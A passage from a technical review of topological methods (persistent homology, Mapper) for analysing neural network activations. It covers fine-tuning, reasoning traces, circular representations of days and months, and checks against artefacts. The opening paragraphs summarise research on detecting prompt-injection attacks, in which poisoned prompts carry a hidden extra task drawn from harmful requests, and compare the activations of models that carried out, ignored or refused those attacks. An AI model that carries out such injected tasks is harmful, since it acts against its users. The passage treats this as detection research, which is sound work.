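The subject matter of the prompts may also explain some of the difference. The poisoned prompts contained an extra task, taken from collections that include harmful requests. Comparing them with prompts with a harmless extra task would help separate the effect of the attack from that of its content.

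One of the study's simpler measures is more closely linked to the models' behaviour. Fay and colleagues found each prompt's nearest neighbours and used PCA to compare their spread along the main direction with their spread in all the others. In the middle layers, the neighbours of attacks that the model carried out or ignored were spread over more directions than those of clean prompts, while the neighbours of attacks that it refused were spread over fewer.

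They also analysed each prompt separately, plotting every neuron as a point whose coordinates were its activations at two consecutive layers. In Mistral, the loops in these point clouds were at first more prominent for clean prompts than for poisoned ones, but became less prominent in deeper layers, with the two diverging at around layer 12. Shuffling the neurons removed the effect, so it depends on how individual neurons' activations change between layers. These results are averages over 1,000 prompts of each kind and do not show how reliably the method would detect a single attack.

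### Changes during fine-tuning

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) followed four models while fine-tuning them to be helpful, harmless or both. The models were TinyLlama and Gemma 3, with about 1 billion parameters each, Phi-3-mini with 3.8 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

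They ran the same 750 prompts through each saved version of a model and built point clouds from the last-token vectors at five layers. To measure the speed of change, they calculated the Wasserstein distance between the persistence diagrams for loops in consecutive versions.

The speed peaked early in training and then fell. In Gemma, the peak came at around step 20 of 300. For 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training goal, a larger share of the total movement took place in the first third of training than in randomly reordered versions. The three models that were retrained with three random seeds showed the same pattern. If the learning rate also rose and then fell, it could have contributed to the peak, so repeating the experiment with a constant rate would be useful.

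Training for different goals changed the topological measures in similar directions, with median cosines between 0.79 and 0.94. Training for harmlessness generally changed them most. The differences between goals were small at the early peak and clearer by the end, when a few loop measures differed by about one to two standard deviations.

The lifetimes of pieces became less even in the three base models and more even in Phi-3, which was already instruction-tuned. Phi-3 was also the only model whose behaviour on harmful prompts changed much. It refused 8 to 40% of them after training, compared with 2 to 3% for the others. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that a model's starting point matters more than its size, but their evidence includes only one instruction-tuned model.

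This study does compare topology with simpler measures. The movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between its points all showed the early peak but soon returned to baseline, while the speed of change in the loops stayed higher. Malhotra and colleagues interpret this as continuing reorganisation that the simpler measures miss. However, a cloud of 750 points can have many small loops, and the Wasserstein distance adds up every small shift. Measuring how far each prompt's vector moves between versions would check for continuing movement directly, since the average distance between points can stay constant while the points change places.

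### Reasoning traces

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering. Two studies built point clouds of vectors computed from the text of these steps, so their results describe the text more than the activations of the model that produced it.

Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Reasoning*, collected eight models' solutions to each of 180 problems from a US mathematics competition. They converted each step into a vector with a separate sentence encoder and scored the solutions by how well their steps matched an expert's. On average, topological measures explained 24% of the variation in the scores, while graph measures such as the number of loops and the average path length explained 6%. Correcting for the larger number of topological measures reduced these figures to 11% and 3%. The researchers caution that using a different encoder or dividing the text into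 steps differently could create or remove loops without changing the logic.

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning organised as a chain, a tree and a general graph. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 67% with chains to 75.5% with trees and 79% with graphs. The average number of loops rose from 0.08 with chains to 0.27 with trees and 0.70 with graphs. But the researchers had added codes to each step's vector to mark its place in the structure, so some of the difference in topology comes from these codes. Among correct solutions, the path that led to the final answer tended to have fewer loops.

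Length is an important baseline for both studies because longer traces have more points, and therefore more pieces at small distances and more chances to form loops. Trees and graphs also contain several lines of reasoning, which could improve accuracy whether or not the steps form loops. Comparing traces with equal numbers of steps would show whether their shape matters.

### Days and months arranged in a circle

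The loops with the clearest meaning in language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found both circles in GPT-2 and Mistral by grouping similar sparse autoencoder features and plotting each group with PCA (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). In GPT-2, they also found a circle for the years of the 20th century.

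Persistent homology can detect a circle of this kind. Seven points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 form a loop that appears at a distance of about 0.87 and lasts until about 1.95. But the persistence diagram would be identical if the days were in random order, so it does not establish that the loop represents the week. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026) describes a way to add this information by giving each point an angle around the detected loop and comparing the angles with known cyclic variables.

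A circle could exist in a model's activations without affecting its answers. GPT-2 has circles for both days and months, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama 3 answered 143.

To test whether Mistral and Llama 3 use the circle, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to map the vector of day $\alpha$ to the point

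$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced its component outside the circle's plane with the average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day's answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector did. This is strong evidence that the models read the day from this plane, but it does not show that they calculate the answer by moving around the circle.

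Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The addition takes place at layer 18, where 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons, perform much of the calculation for days, months, hours and ordinary sums.

They tested this by copying part of the activation from one question to another. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from the August question into an addition problem made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. The copied result matched the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers with an extra 100. At the position where the model produces its answer, they could not reliably find the circle until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. The model thus seems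 to use the circle to help represent the starting day or month and the answer, and ordinary addition to get from one to the other.

The circle may come from patterns in the training text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that word vectors built from counts of which words occur together also arrange the months in a circle. The circle remained even when the researchers removed all counts of months occurring with other months, as long as they included strongly seasonal words. A model could therefore learn the circle without needing calendar arithmetic.

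In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) examined whether the space between the activations for two days of the week is meaningful. They fitted a smooth curve through the average vectors of the days and moved Llama 3.1's activations along it. The model's answers passed through the days in order, whereas moving the activations in a straight line made the answers jump between days that are not adjacent. Distances along the curve also correlated more strongly with differences in the model's output than straight-line distances did (0.99 versus 0.89 for days, and 0.89 versus 0.53 for months).

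In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the steering at layer 2 instead of layer 28 and found that the output changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. The change at layer 28 may be smooth because few layers remain to process the activation before the output.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases like "very late on Monday" shift the vector towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this, but clock times shifted the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move in a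 different direction, derived from early and late times, changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence could refer to either of two days, its vector moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed in line with one of them.

Finally, they examined tens of thousands of web excerpts that ended with the name of a day. In the plane of the circle, the vectors for a single day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. After they subtracted the effect of the preceding words, the spread fell to 0.23 radii and seven separate clusters appeared. Persistent homology on the raw vectors could easily miss this circle, because the days overlap and the vectors vary in thousands of other dimensions.

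## Telling real branches and loops from artefacts

Noise can hide a real loop, as it may with the circle of weekdays. A Mapper graph can also show a branch that isn't real, because changing its settings can add or remove branches even when the activations stay the same.

### The nine points at other linking distances

The nine-point example gave a Y when Mapper linked points up to 1.5 apart. With the same points, lens and intervals, changing the linking distance gives four different graphs.

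| Linking distance | Nodes | Edges | Separate pieces | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 12 | 3 | 9 | Fragments |
| 1 to just below 1.41 | 10 | 3 | 7 | Fragments |
| 1.41 to just below 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Y |
| 4 and above | 3 | 2 | 1 | Chain |

At a linking distance of 4.5, the points (5,2) and (5,−2) link in the last slice because they are 4 apart, so the two arms become one cluster and the branch disappears. At 1.2, the points on the stem still link, but the points on the arms are 1.41 from their neighbours, so each forms its own cluster.

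The Y appears over an almost threefold range of distances, which is good evidence that it does not depend on a lucky choice of distance. But the choice of intervals also matters. Suppose we keep the distance at 1.5 and use only two intervals, [0.5, 4.5] and [4, 7]. The first slice forms one cluster, and the second splits into an upper and a lower arm. The graph is then three nodes in a row, with the stem in the middle, and points along a straight line could give the same graph.

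### A different radius for every layer

With real activations, the linking distance is the DBSCAN radius ε, and researchers usually set it separately for each layer. Purvine and colleagues used these values for ResNet-18:

| Patches in the cloud | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random patch per picture | 4.50 | 6.80 | 7.69 | 5.04 | 4.22 | 8.71 |
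| All patches | 3.50 | 4.50 | 5.41 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 8.52 |
| Top foreground patch | 4.99 | 8.51 | 11.87 | 9.29 | 8.50 | 10.65 |
| Top background patch | 4.85 | 8.20 | 12.41 | 9.20 | 8.19 | 12.09 |

Using a different radius ε for each layer is reasonable because the elbow rule adapts it to the spacing of that layer's points. But when both the activations and ε change between two layers, the graphs alone do not show which change caused a branch to appear.

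This matters for two of the main findings about ResNet-18. In the graphs of random patches and of all patches, the class branches were clear at layer 16 but weaker at layer 15. Between those layers, the radius ε more than doubles for random patches and more than triples for all patches. The branches change least for foreground patches, where they were already notable at layer 15 and ε rises by only about 25%.

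Purvine and colleagues attribute the early branches to the choice of patches. This may be correct, but a different choice also changes the spacing of the points. Rebuilding the layer 15 graph of random patches with radii from about 2 to 9 would help separate the two explanations. Clear branches at some radius in that range would mean that the layer already separates the classes and that the original radius hid this.

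TopoAct's published graphs allow a similar check without any new computation. The loop of dog and fox nodes at layer 4d comes from a graph with ε fixed at 1,000. If the loop is missing from the graph that uses the layer's elbow value of 980, it would be too fragile to interpret. At layer 5a, the bird–dog fork comes from the graph with ε at 1,000 and the loop of bird nodes from the one with ε at 790, so each could be looked for in the other graph.

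### Tuning until the expected picture appears

Rathore and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, since someone who tries many settings will probably remember the graphs that make sense. Their language examples did not all use the same settings. The fork between "after" and "when" comes from a graph with 40% overlap instead of the usual 30%, and the fork between the uses of "in" comes from a graph with 100 intervals instead of 80. Purvine and colleagues chose the number of intervals, the overlap and minPts by hand.

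*Any Graph is a Mapper Graph* proves that suitable settings can produce any graph, for example with a lens that assigns three numbers to each point. In *The Inverse Mapper Problem for Two-Dimensional Data*, Belton and Schnider (2026) proved a related result for points in a plane and the more usual lens, which assigns one number to each point. For any tree-shaped graph, and any set of points in general position with at least as many points as the graph has nodes, some clustering of the points produces that graph. If we nudged the nine points so that no three lay on a line, we could therefore get a Y, a chain or a star with eight arms.

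The proof uses two intervals that each contain all the data, and a clustering designed to produce the desired tree. An analyst using DBSCAN with one radius has far less freedom. Still, the result means that a branching graph is evidence about the data only to the extent that the settings were chosen for reasons other than how the graph looks.

The usual advice is to try a grid of settings and trust the structures that persist across many of them. Carrière, Michel and Oudot (2017), in *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper*, object that this gives no statistical guarantee. *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* distinguishes stability under changed settings, stability under changed data, and bias, where a graph consistently shows something false, such as a hole that does not exist. A grid search does not detect bias. For example, short vectors tend to fall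 into one cluster at many settings, whatever their directions.

Rathore and colleagues say that confirmation bias cannot be resolved without automatic tuning. This seems too pessimistic. A researcher could choose the settings using half of the images, write down which forks to expect, and build the graph from the other half. Reporting how many settings they tried, and how many forks had no clear meaning, would also help readers judge the remaining forks.

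### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Carrière and colleagues proved a limit on how far a Mapper graph can differ from the Reeb graph, its continuous counterpart. Let $r$ be the length of each interval, $g$ the overlap as a fraction of that length, and $\delta$ the linking distance. For a lens such as vector length, which never changes by more than the distance between two points, the theorem states that

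$$d(\text{Reeb graph}, \text{Mapper graph}) \le r + 2\delta$$

The distance $d$ compares the extended persistence diagrams of the two graphs, which record the range of lens values that each trunk, branch and loop spans. These diagrams can therefore show a fork, unlike the ordinary persistence diagrams of point clouds. They do not record how these features are connected, so two different graphs can have the same diagram.

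The theorem has three main conditions. The linking distance must be small compared with the bends and narrow gaps of the true shape. Every part of the shape must have a sampled point within a quarter of the linking distance. Any two linked points must have lens values that differ by less than the overlap, $gr$. The nine-point example breaks the last condition, because its overlaps are 0.4 wide and some linked points have lens values more than 1 apart. Its graph is still correct, so a graph can be correct even when the conditions are not all met.

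Most Mapper graphs of activations probably don't meet the condition on overlaps either. In TopoAct's main graphs, which use 70 intervals with 30% overlap, the overlap is certain to exceed the difference in length between linked vectors only if the range of lengths is more than about 164 times ε. At the last layer, where ε is 260, this means a range of about 43,000. Linked vectors may be closer in length than in this worst case, which anyone with the activations could check. The theorem also applies to a simpler clustering rule than DBSCAN. It requires an overlap below 50%, and a third of TopoAct's published graphs don't meet that requirement.

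Even if every condition held, the error bound would be too large to confirm the smallest features. A loop is guaranteed to be real only if it spans more than twice the bound, which is $2r + 4\delta$. The six-node loop of dogs and foxes covers at most four intervals, and the midpoints of the first and last are $2.1r$ apart. The guarantee would apply only if ε were less than a fortieth of an interval, which is implausible for a radius large enough to give most vectors five neighbours, so this theorem cannot show that the loop is real, although it may be.

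Carrière and colleagues also derive a rule for choosing the settings:

1. Take a random subset of $n/(\log n)^{1+\beta}$ points, where $\beta$ is a small positive number. For TopoAct's 300,000 vectors, this would be about 24,000.
2. Find the point in the full data that is farthest from the subset, and use its distance to the nearest subset point as $\delta$. In practice, they average this over 100 subsets.
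3. Choose an overlap $g$ between a third and a half.
4. Find the largest difference in lens value between any two points within $\delta$ of each other, and set $r$ slightly above that difference divided by $g$.

With these settings, Mapper approaches the Reeb graph about as fast as any method can. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/b}$, where $b$ is the dimension of the shape. Halving the error therefore takes $2^b$ times as many points, or 1,024 times as many for a ten-dimensional shape. The second step also lets a single outlier determine $\delta$, so one unusual activation vector could make the radius large enough to merge everything else. Carrière and colleagues acknowledge that Mapper is sensitive to outliers, and they removed points in sparse regions from one noisy dataset before building its graph.

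They used the bootstrap to judge individual features, resampling the data with replacement, rebuilding the graph 100 times and measuring how far its diagram moved. They treated features that were short compared with these movements as possible artefacts. In the diabetes data, with 145 patients, both arms passed this test at the 85% level. The graph of 72 photographs of a toy duck on a turntable showed the expected loop, but there were too few pictures for the bootstrap to confirm it. A real loop can therefore fail the test because the sample is small. They had no proof that the bootstrap is valid for Mapper, and their confidence regions with a theoretical guarantee were still very large with 10 million points.

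Brown, Bobrowski and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Convergence and Stability of Random Mapper Graphs*, proved a convergence result that drops Carrière and colleagues' requirement that the shape be smooth. That requirement rules out three lines meeting at a point but allows a surface like a pair of trousers. If the points come from a distribution concentrated near the shape, the probability that a modified Mapper graph differs from the Reeb graph by no more than the resolution of the cover approaches 1 as the number of points grows. The result does not specify how many points are enough, and structures finer than the cover can still be wrong. The graph's stability also depends on where the interval boundaries lie relative to the lens values at which the shape forks or joins.

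Rathore and colleagues concluded that they could not rely on either result for activations. Carrière and colleagues assume that the region around every point of the shape has at least a certain probability of being sampled, which rules out very thinly sampled parts. Nobody can verify this for the activations of a trained network, because the sample is the only evidence about the shape. Rathore and colleagues also could not show that 300,000 vectors were enough. Bei Wang is an author of both Rathore's paper and Brown's, so Rathore's team was familiar with the theory.

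*Gromov-Wasserstein bound between Reeb and Mapper graphs* (2025) treats the Mapper graph as a space with distances and weights. Comparing graphs this way can account for how their parts are arranged, which extended persistence diagrams leave out. But any convergence theorem only connects the graph to the shape of the activations as seen through the chosen lens, so it cannot show that the network uses a fork to reach its answer.

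### Automatic and learned settings

Researchers have automated several of the choices, mostly outside the study of neural networks. *Improving Mapper's Robustness by Varying Resolution According to Lens-Space Density* (2024) adjusts the cover to the density of the lens values. *Topological Data Analysis for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Customer Segmentation* (2025) uses a clustering method that sets its main parameter by bootstrapping. It also computes a confidence region to guide the choice of cover, but the region does not identify a single best setting. *MAPLE* (2026), a prediction method, uses the data to select the cover.

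Differentiable Mapper, which Oulhaj and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns the lens. The user supplies a family of lenses and a score, and the program searches for the lens that scores best. This could suit activations, where vector length is used as the lens mostly by convention. But a search that rewards separate classes would tend to find them, so the result would need testing on inputs not used in the search.

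Scoccola, Lim and Harrington (2025) remove the lens in *Cover Learning for Large-Scale Topology Representation*. Their program, ShapeDiscover, learns overlapping groups from a graph of neighbouring points. Each point has a degree of membership between 0 and 1 in every group, and at least one of these must equal 1. The program adjusts the memberships to favour groups that are small, have short boundaries and are in one piece. It then applies a threshold to turn the memberships into ordinary groups.

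On artificial and real data, ShapeDiscover recovered the correct topology with smaller complexes than earlier methods needed. Scoccola and colleagues also argue that its parameters are more intuitive than Mapper's. The user still makes choices, including how to build the neighbour graph and how much weight to give each goal. Learned settings leave less room to adjust a graph by eye, but its features still need testing. *A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm, a Topological Data Analysis Technique* (2025) still lists sensitivity to settings among the method's major unsolved problems.

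### Stable diagrams and noise in many coordinates

Persistent homology has a stronger guarantee, and needs no lens or cover. David Cohen-Steiner, Herbert Edelsbrunner and John Harer proved a stability theorem for persistence diagrams in 2005. For a Vietoris–Rips complex, it implies that if no point moves by more than $\eta$, then

$$d_B(D, D') \le 2\eta$$

where $D$ and $D'$ are the diagrams before and after the move, and $d_B$ is the bottleneck distance. The factor of 2 is there because two points can move in opposite directions. In the unit square, the loop appears at 1 and disappears at 1.41. If each corner moves by at most 0.05, the loop must appear by 1.1 and last until at least 1.31, so it survives.

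Purvine and colleagues describe robustness to noise as a hallmark of topological data analysis. For persistence diagrams, the theorem supports this when the points move only a little. But in a space with many dimensions, small changes in each coordinate can add up to a large movement. If every coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a point in $d$ dimensions typically moves by about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The typical distance between two noisy points is about

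$$\sqrt{(\text{true distance})^2 + 2\sigma^2 d}$$

For a circle of radius 1 and $\sigma = 0.25$, this gives:

| Dimensions | Two points at the same place on the circle | Two points on opposite sides | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.06 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 2.50 | 3.20 | 1.28 |
| 768 | 9.80 | 10.00 | 1.02 |

With 768 coordinates, as in BERT, opposite points on the circle would be only 2% farther apart than points at the same place on it. The circle is still present, but the distances hardly reflect it. The theorem still holds but guarantees nothing useful here, because the points have moved much farther than the width of the circle.

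Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, tested how well persistent homology detects a loop in noisy, high-dimensional data. They placed 1,000 points on a circle in up to 50 dimensions, added noise, and computed the persistence diagram. Their score is $(p_1 - p_2)/p_1$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the lifetimes of the two longest-lived loops. It is close to 1 when one loop stands out and 0 when the two last equally long. With ordinary distances in 50 dimensions, the score fell to zero at a noise level of about 0.2. With the noise fixed at 0.25, they found no persistent loop above roughly 30 dimensions.

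Their remedy is to link each point to its nearest neighbours and measure distances by random walks on the resulting graph. One such measure, effective resistance, is based on the average number of steps a random walk takes from one point to another and back, with a correction for large graphs. Because it takes every route into account, a few false links across the circle have little effect. Shortest-path distance is more fragile because one false link can create a shortcut, and in the noisy circle it improved only modestly on ordinary distance. This is a concern for the layer-by-layer study by Naitzat and colleagues, which measured distance by counting links between neighbours.

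Damrich and colleagues compared ordinary distance with twelve alternatives on five artificial shapes. The two random-walk distances, effective resistance and diffusion distance, did best on most of the shapes, but on a torus effective resistance only matched ordinary distance and diffusion distance did poorly. They also tested the distances on six sets of gene measurements from single cells, where biology predicts the number of loops. In the malaria data, both random-walk distances found the two expected loops, which ordinary persistent homology missed. Some long-lived loops in these datasets were still implausible, so the researchers recommend inspecting which points form each loop. They have no proof that random-walk distances work in general.

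They suggest neural network activations as a possible application. For activations, "noise" means variation unrelated to the feature of interest, such as the effect of the words before "Monday". The total variation across all coordinates matters, and it is rarely spread equally among them. A 768-dimensional layer whose activations vary mainly in 20 directions may therefore be much easier to study than one would expect from the table.

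The same effect makes Mapper harder to tune. DBSCAN relies on distances, and when these are similar, only a narrow range of ε avoids both discarding most points and merging them. In the 50-dimensional example, most of the typical distances lie between 2.5 and 3.2, so a modest change in ε could alter the whole graph.

### Checks a study can run

The simplest check on a fork is to rebuild the graph from many random subsets of the inputs and count how often the fork reappears. Matching nodes across graphs by their shared inputs shows whether it is the same fork. Smaller subsets have wider gaps between points, so DBSCAN's ε has to be re-estimated for each one. Drawing with replacement keeps the sample at its original size but creates duplicates, which DBSCAN counts as neighbours at distance zero. A rare input drawn five times could then form a cluster by itself.

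A sensible check varies ε as a multiple of each layer's elbow value, for example from half to twice that value, along with the number and position of the intervals. If a fork appears at layer 16 over a threefold range of ε but at layer 15 only at one value, that would be good evidence that the layers differ, and much stronger evidence than comparing one graph from each layer at a single setting.

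Shuffling the class labels tests whether the branches line up with the classes better than chance. The researcher keeps the graph fixed and recalculates its purity after each shuffle. With ten equally common classes, five points with random labels have about four different labels on average, while 50 points nearly always include all ten. The shuffles therefore give the purity expected from node sizes alone. When a cloud contains several patches from each picture, the researcher has to shuffle labels between whole pictures, keeping one label for all patches of a picture, because those patches may cluster together for reasons unrelated to its class.

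Shuffling the labels tests whether a fork matches the labels, not whether the fork exists. Another baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Its activations still reflect differences in colour and texture, so it might partly separate ships on blue water from frogs on green leaves. If a branch is equally clear in the untrained network, it is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

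A random cloud with the same average and covariance as the activations shows how often forks and loops arise without any finer structure. PCA would find the same main directions and spreads in both clouds, so any reliable difference between their Mapper graphs must come from something PCA does not measure. That difference could still be trivial. For example, many layers produce no negative numbers, while a standard random cloud contains plenty. The vector lengths may also be distributed differently, which changes how many points each slice contains. A second baseline that keeps each vector's length but randomises its direction would help control for this difference in lengths.

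Only an intervention can show that the network uses the structure. For the horse–deer fork, a researcher could move vectors from the mixed node towards the deer branch and check whether the network answers "deer" more often, with moves of the same length in other directions as a comparison. The same test would be more informative on the wheel–tread fork, because that fork is in the middle of its network, not at the last layer.

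### Which checks the main studies ran

No study ran all of these checks, and the Mapper studies ran fewer baselines than the best work with persistent homology.

| Study | Main checks |
|---|---|
| Rathore and colleagues, TopoAct | Six graphs with different settings for each InceptionV1 layer, other networks, PCA on the vectors from selected forks |
| Purvine and colleagues | Several ways of choosing patches, noisy images, other networks, 100 training runs for persistence diagrams only |
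| Liu and colleagues, prediction lenses | 100 retrainings of the last layer, 10,000 random groups of photographs as a baseline |
| Naitzat and colleagues | Artificial data of known shape, at least 30 networks per design, three scales for the handwritten digits |
| Fay and colleagues | 64 samples of each kind of prompt, six models, shuffled neurons as a baseline |
| Engels and colleagues | Changing the activations and measuring the effect on the answer |

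Neither Rathore and colleagues nor Purvine and colleagues report a comparison with shuffled labels, an untrained network or a matched random point cloud, and neither team intervened on the activations. Rathore and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how stable their findings are to changes in the input images or the sampled patches. The PCA checks show that the vectors in the selected branches differ, but not how many equally distinct forks would appear by chance.

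Purvine and colleagues averaged their distances between persistence diagrams over ten random batches of 1,000 images, and the results varied only moderately between batches. Their noise experiment on the Mapper graphs changed only the images, so it doesn't show how sensitive the graphs are to the Mapper settings.

The single-class branches at the last layer of ResNet-18 would almost certainly pass a test with shuffled labels. If ten classes are equally common and the labels are independent, the chance that ten points all share a label is one in a billion. A baseline is needed most for claims about earlier layers, small loops, and forks whose meaning someone inferred from a few pictures.

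Testing whether a branch or loop is real takes less computation than one might expect. Rathore and colleagues report 15 to 30 minutes per graph, so 100 resampled graphs of one InceptionV1 layer would take about 25 to 50 hours on their servers. A test with shuffled labels needs only one graph, because the labels aren't used to build it.

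## What the graphs show that scatter maps miss, and the reverse

A Mapper graph requires more choices than a scatter map, so it is worth drawing only if it shows something that PCA, t-SNE and UMAP miss. The main argument for Mapper is that it groups points in the full space, while a scatter map has to distort a high-dimensional cloud to flatten it.

### Why a flat map must distort

At most three points on a flat map can all be the same distance apart. With four, the closest arrangement is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides. In $d$ dimensions the limit is $d + 1$ points, so 513 inputs could all be the same distance apart in a layer with 512 neurons, and no flat map could show them that way.

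The problem grows with the number of points. Let $M$ be the largest distance between any two of $n$ points on a map and $m$ the smallest. If we draw a disc of radius $m/2$ around every point, the discs do not overlap, and they all fit inside a disc of radius $M + m/2$. Comparing the areas gives $n(m/2)^2 \le (M + m/2)^2$, and therefore

$$\frac{M}{m} \ge \frac{\sqrt{n} - 1}{2}$$

With 10,000 points, the largest distance on the map is at least 49 times the smallest, even if all the distances were equal in the original space. Variation in many coordinates makes the distances between activation vectors more nearly equal, though not exactly so. In the noisy circle with 768 coordinates, points on opposite sides of the circle were only 2% farther apart than points at the same position on it.

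Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, prove a related result for every way of flattening. If the points lie at random on a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all of them get a false neighbour, a point that is far away on the sphere but very close on the map. For t-SNE, they also prove that the best-scoring map of equidistant points puts them all in the same spot. Programs may produce a different arrangement, and the paper's numerical examples are less extreme. In those examples, t-SNE drew all the points very close together but still separated the main clusters, although it lost much of the structure inside each one.

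These proofs concern points with little structure, whereas a layer's activations may lie near a much simpler shape. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) reports that keeping all distances among 10,000 points within 20% of their true values takes at least 1,842 dimensions, but that number comes from a formula that covers any arrangement of points. Points that lie on a flat sheet need only two dimensions, so the distortion in a particular map has to be measured.

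### How much t-SNE and UMAP lose

Nearly every paper on gene activity in single cells contains a t-SNE or UMAP map. To test how well these maps preserve neighbours, Chari and Pachter listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data and on the map. They compared the lists using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two lists share about 14 of their 30 cells, so the maps typically lost more than half of the true neighbours.

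Chari and Pachter also picked out small groups of cells that were all equally close together, and others that were all equally far apart. UMAP scattered both kinds of group in the same way, so a reader could not tell them apart on the map. Flattening such groups raised the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest by a factor of between 4 and 200. They concluded that such maps do more harm than good in exploring data. To make the point, they wrote a program that forces any data into the outline of an elephant, and found that the elephant preserved distances between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

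Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those results but objected that the measures only tested distances. They counted neighbours instead. On the t-SNE and UMAP maps, more than 90% of a cell's neighbours belonged to its own type, compared with less than 62% for PCA and the elephant. The maps recovered only 15 to 40% of the exact neighbours in the original data, but PCA and the elephant recovered less than 5%. Because earlier researchers had defined the cell types by clustering the same data, Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and got the same result.

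The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A map can lose most of a point's exact neighbours and still put it among others of its kind. Lause and colleagues accept that the maps distort distances and advise against taking measurements from them, but recommend using them to form hypotheses that can then be checked in the full space. If a t-SNE map of an image classifier's layer places horses among horses, that is decent evidence that the layer groups them, but the width of the gap between horses and deer is not evidence of anything.

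Results for neural networks are similar. Han (2026), in *Quantifying Local and Global Fidelity of Nonlinear Embeddings*, scored maps of twelve large datasets, several of which consisted of vectors from trained networks. The score is the share $s_k$ of each point's $k$ nearest neighbours that are still among its $k$ nearest on the map, corrected for chance:

$$\nu_k = \frac{(n-1)\,s_k - k}{n - 1 - k}$$

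A random map scores 0 and a perfect map scores 1. With $k = 10$, the score measures whether the map keeps close neighbours. With $k$ near half the data, it measures whether the map keeps the overall layout, because it then depends on which half of the data is nearer to each point.

A vision network turned images of tumour tissue into vectors. On average, the t-SNE map of these vectors kept 6.0 of each image's 10 nearest neighbours, the UMAP map 4.1 and the PCA map 0.4. Maps of larger datasets can lose more neighbours. With one million text passages, t-SNE kept about a quarter of the 10 nearest. The maps also preserved the overall layout poorly. In a test on a sample of handwritten digits, the other digits were divided into a half nearer to a given digit and a half farther away. The PCA map put 66% of them in the correct half and the t-SNE map 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

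Han also tested the common belief that t-SNE is better for small neighbourhoods and PCA for the large-scale layout. This held for BERT's vectors of news articles. For the million passages, PCA became more faithful than t-SNE once groups exceeded about 150,000. For ResNet-18's vectors of CIFAR-10 images, t-SNE kept close neighbours better, but the difference in overall layout was within sampling error. Han invented two of the methods in the study, a refinement of t-SNE and a variant of PCA, but the comparisons between the standard methods do not depend on them.

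Scatter maps can show false structure as well as hide real structure. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which t-SNE draws two clear clusters from points that are nearly equidistant, and another in which it draws a shapeless blob from data with two clusters and one badly placed outlier. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) reports that UMAP split a class in two on one run and kept it whole on another with the same settings. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists nonexistent trajectories among the known faults of these methods, so a branch on a scatter map may not be in the data.

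### The leg–face branch

The best-documented case of a branch that scatter maps miss is at layer 4c of InceptionV1, in the middle of the network. The branching node contains 381 activation vectors, and its three most common classes are rugby balls, Indian elephants and wigs. The photographs suggest a connection between these seemingly unrelated classes. Those of rugby players and elephants contain both legs and faces, and those of wigs contain human faces.

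One branch leads to dogs and horses, and its synthetic pictures look like animal legs. The example photographs on the other branch all include humans, mostly in close-ups of faces, although its classes do not suggest people. Rathore and colleagues conclude that the layer separates leg features from face features where the branches split.

They then highlighted the same vectors on t-SNE and UMAP maps of all 300,000 vectors. The points were scattered across the entirety of both maps, with no sign of a fork. A PCA map of the whole layer showed no branches or clusters either.

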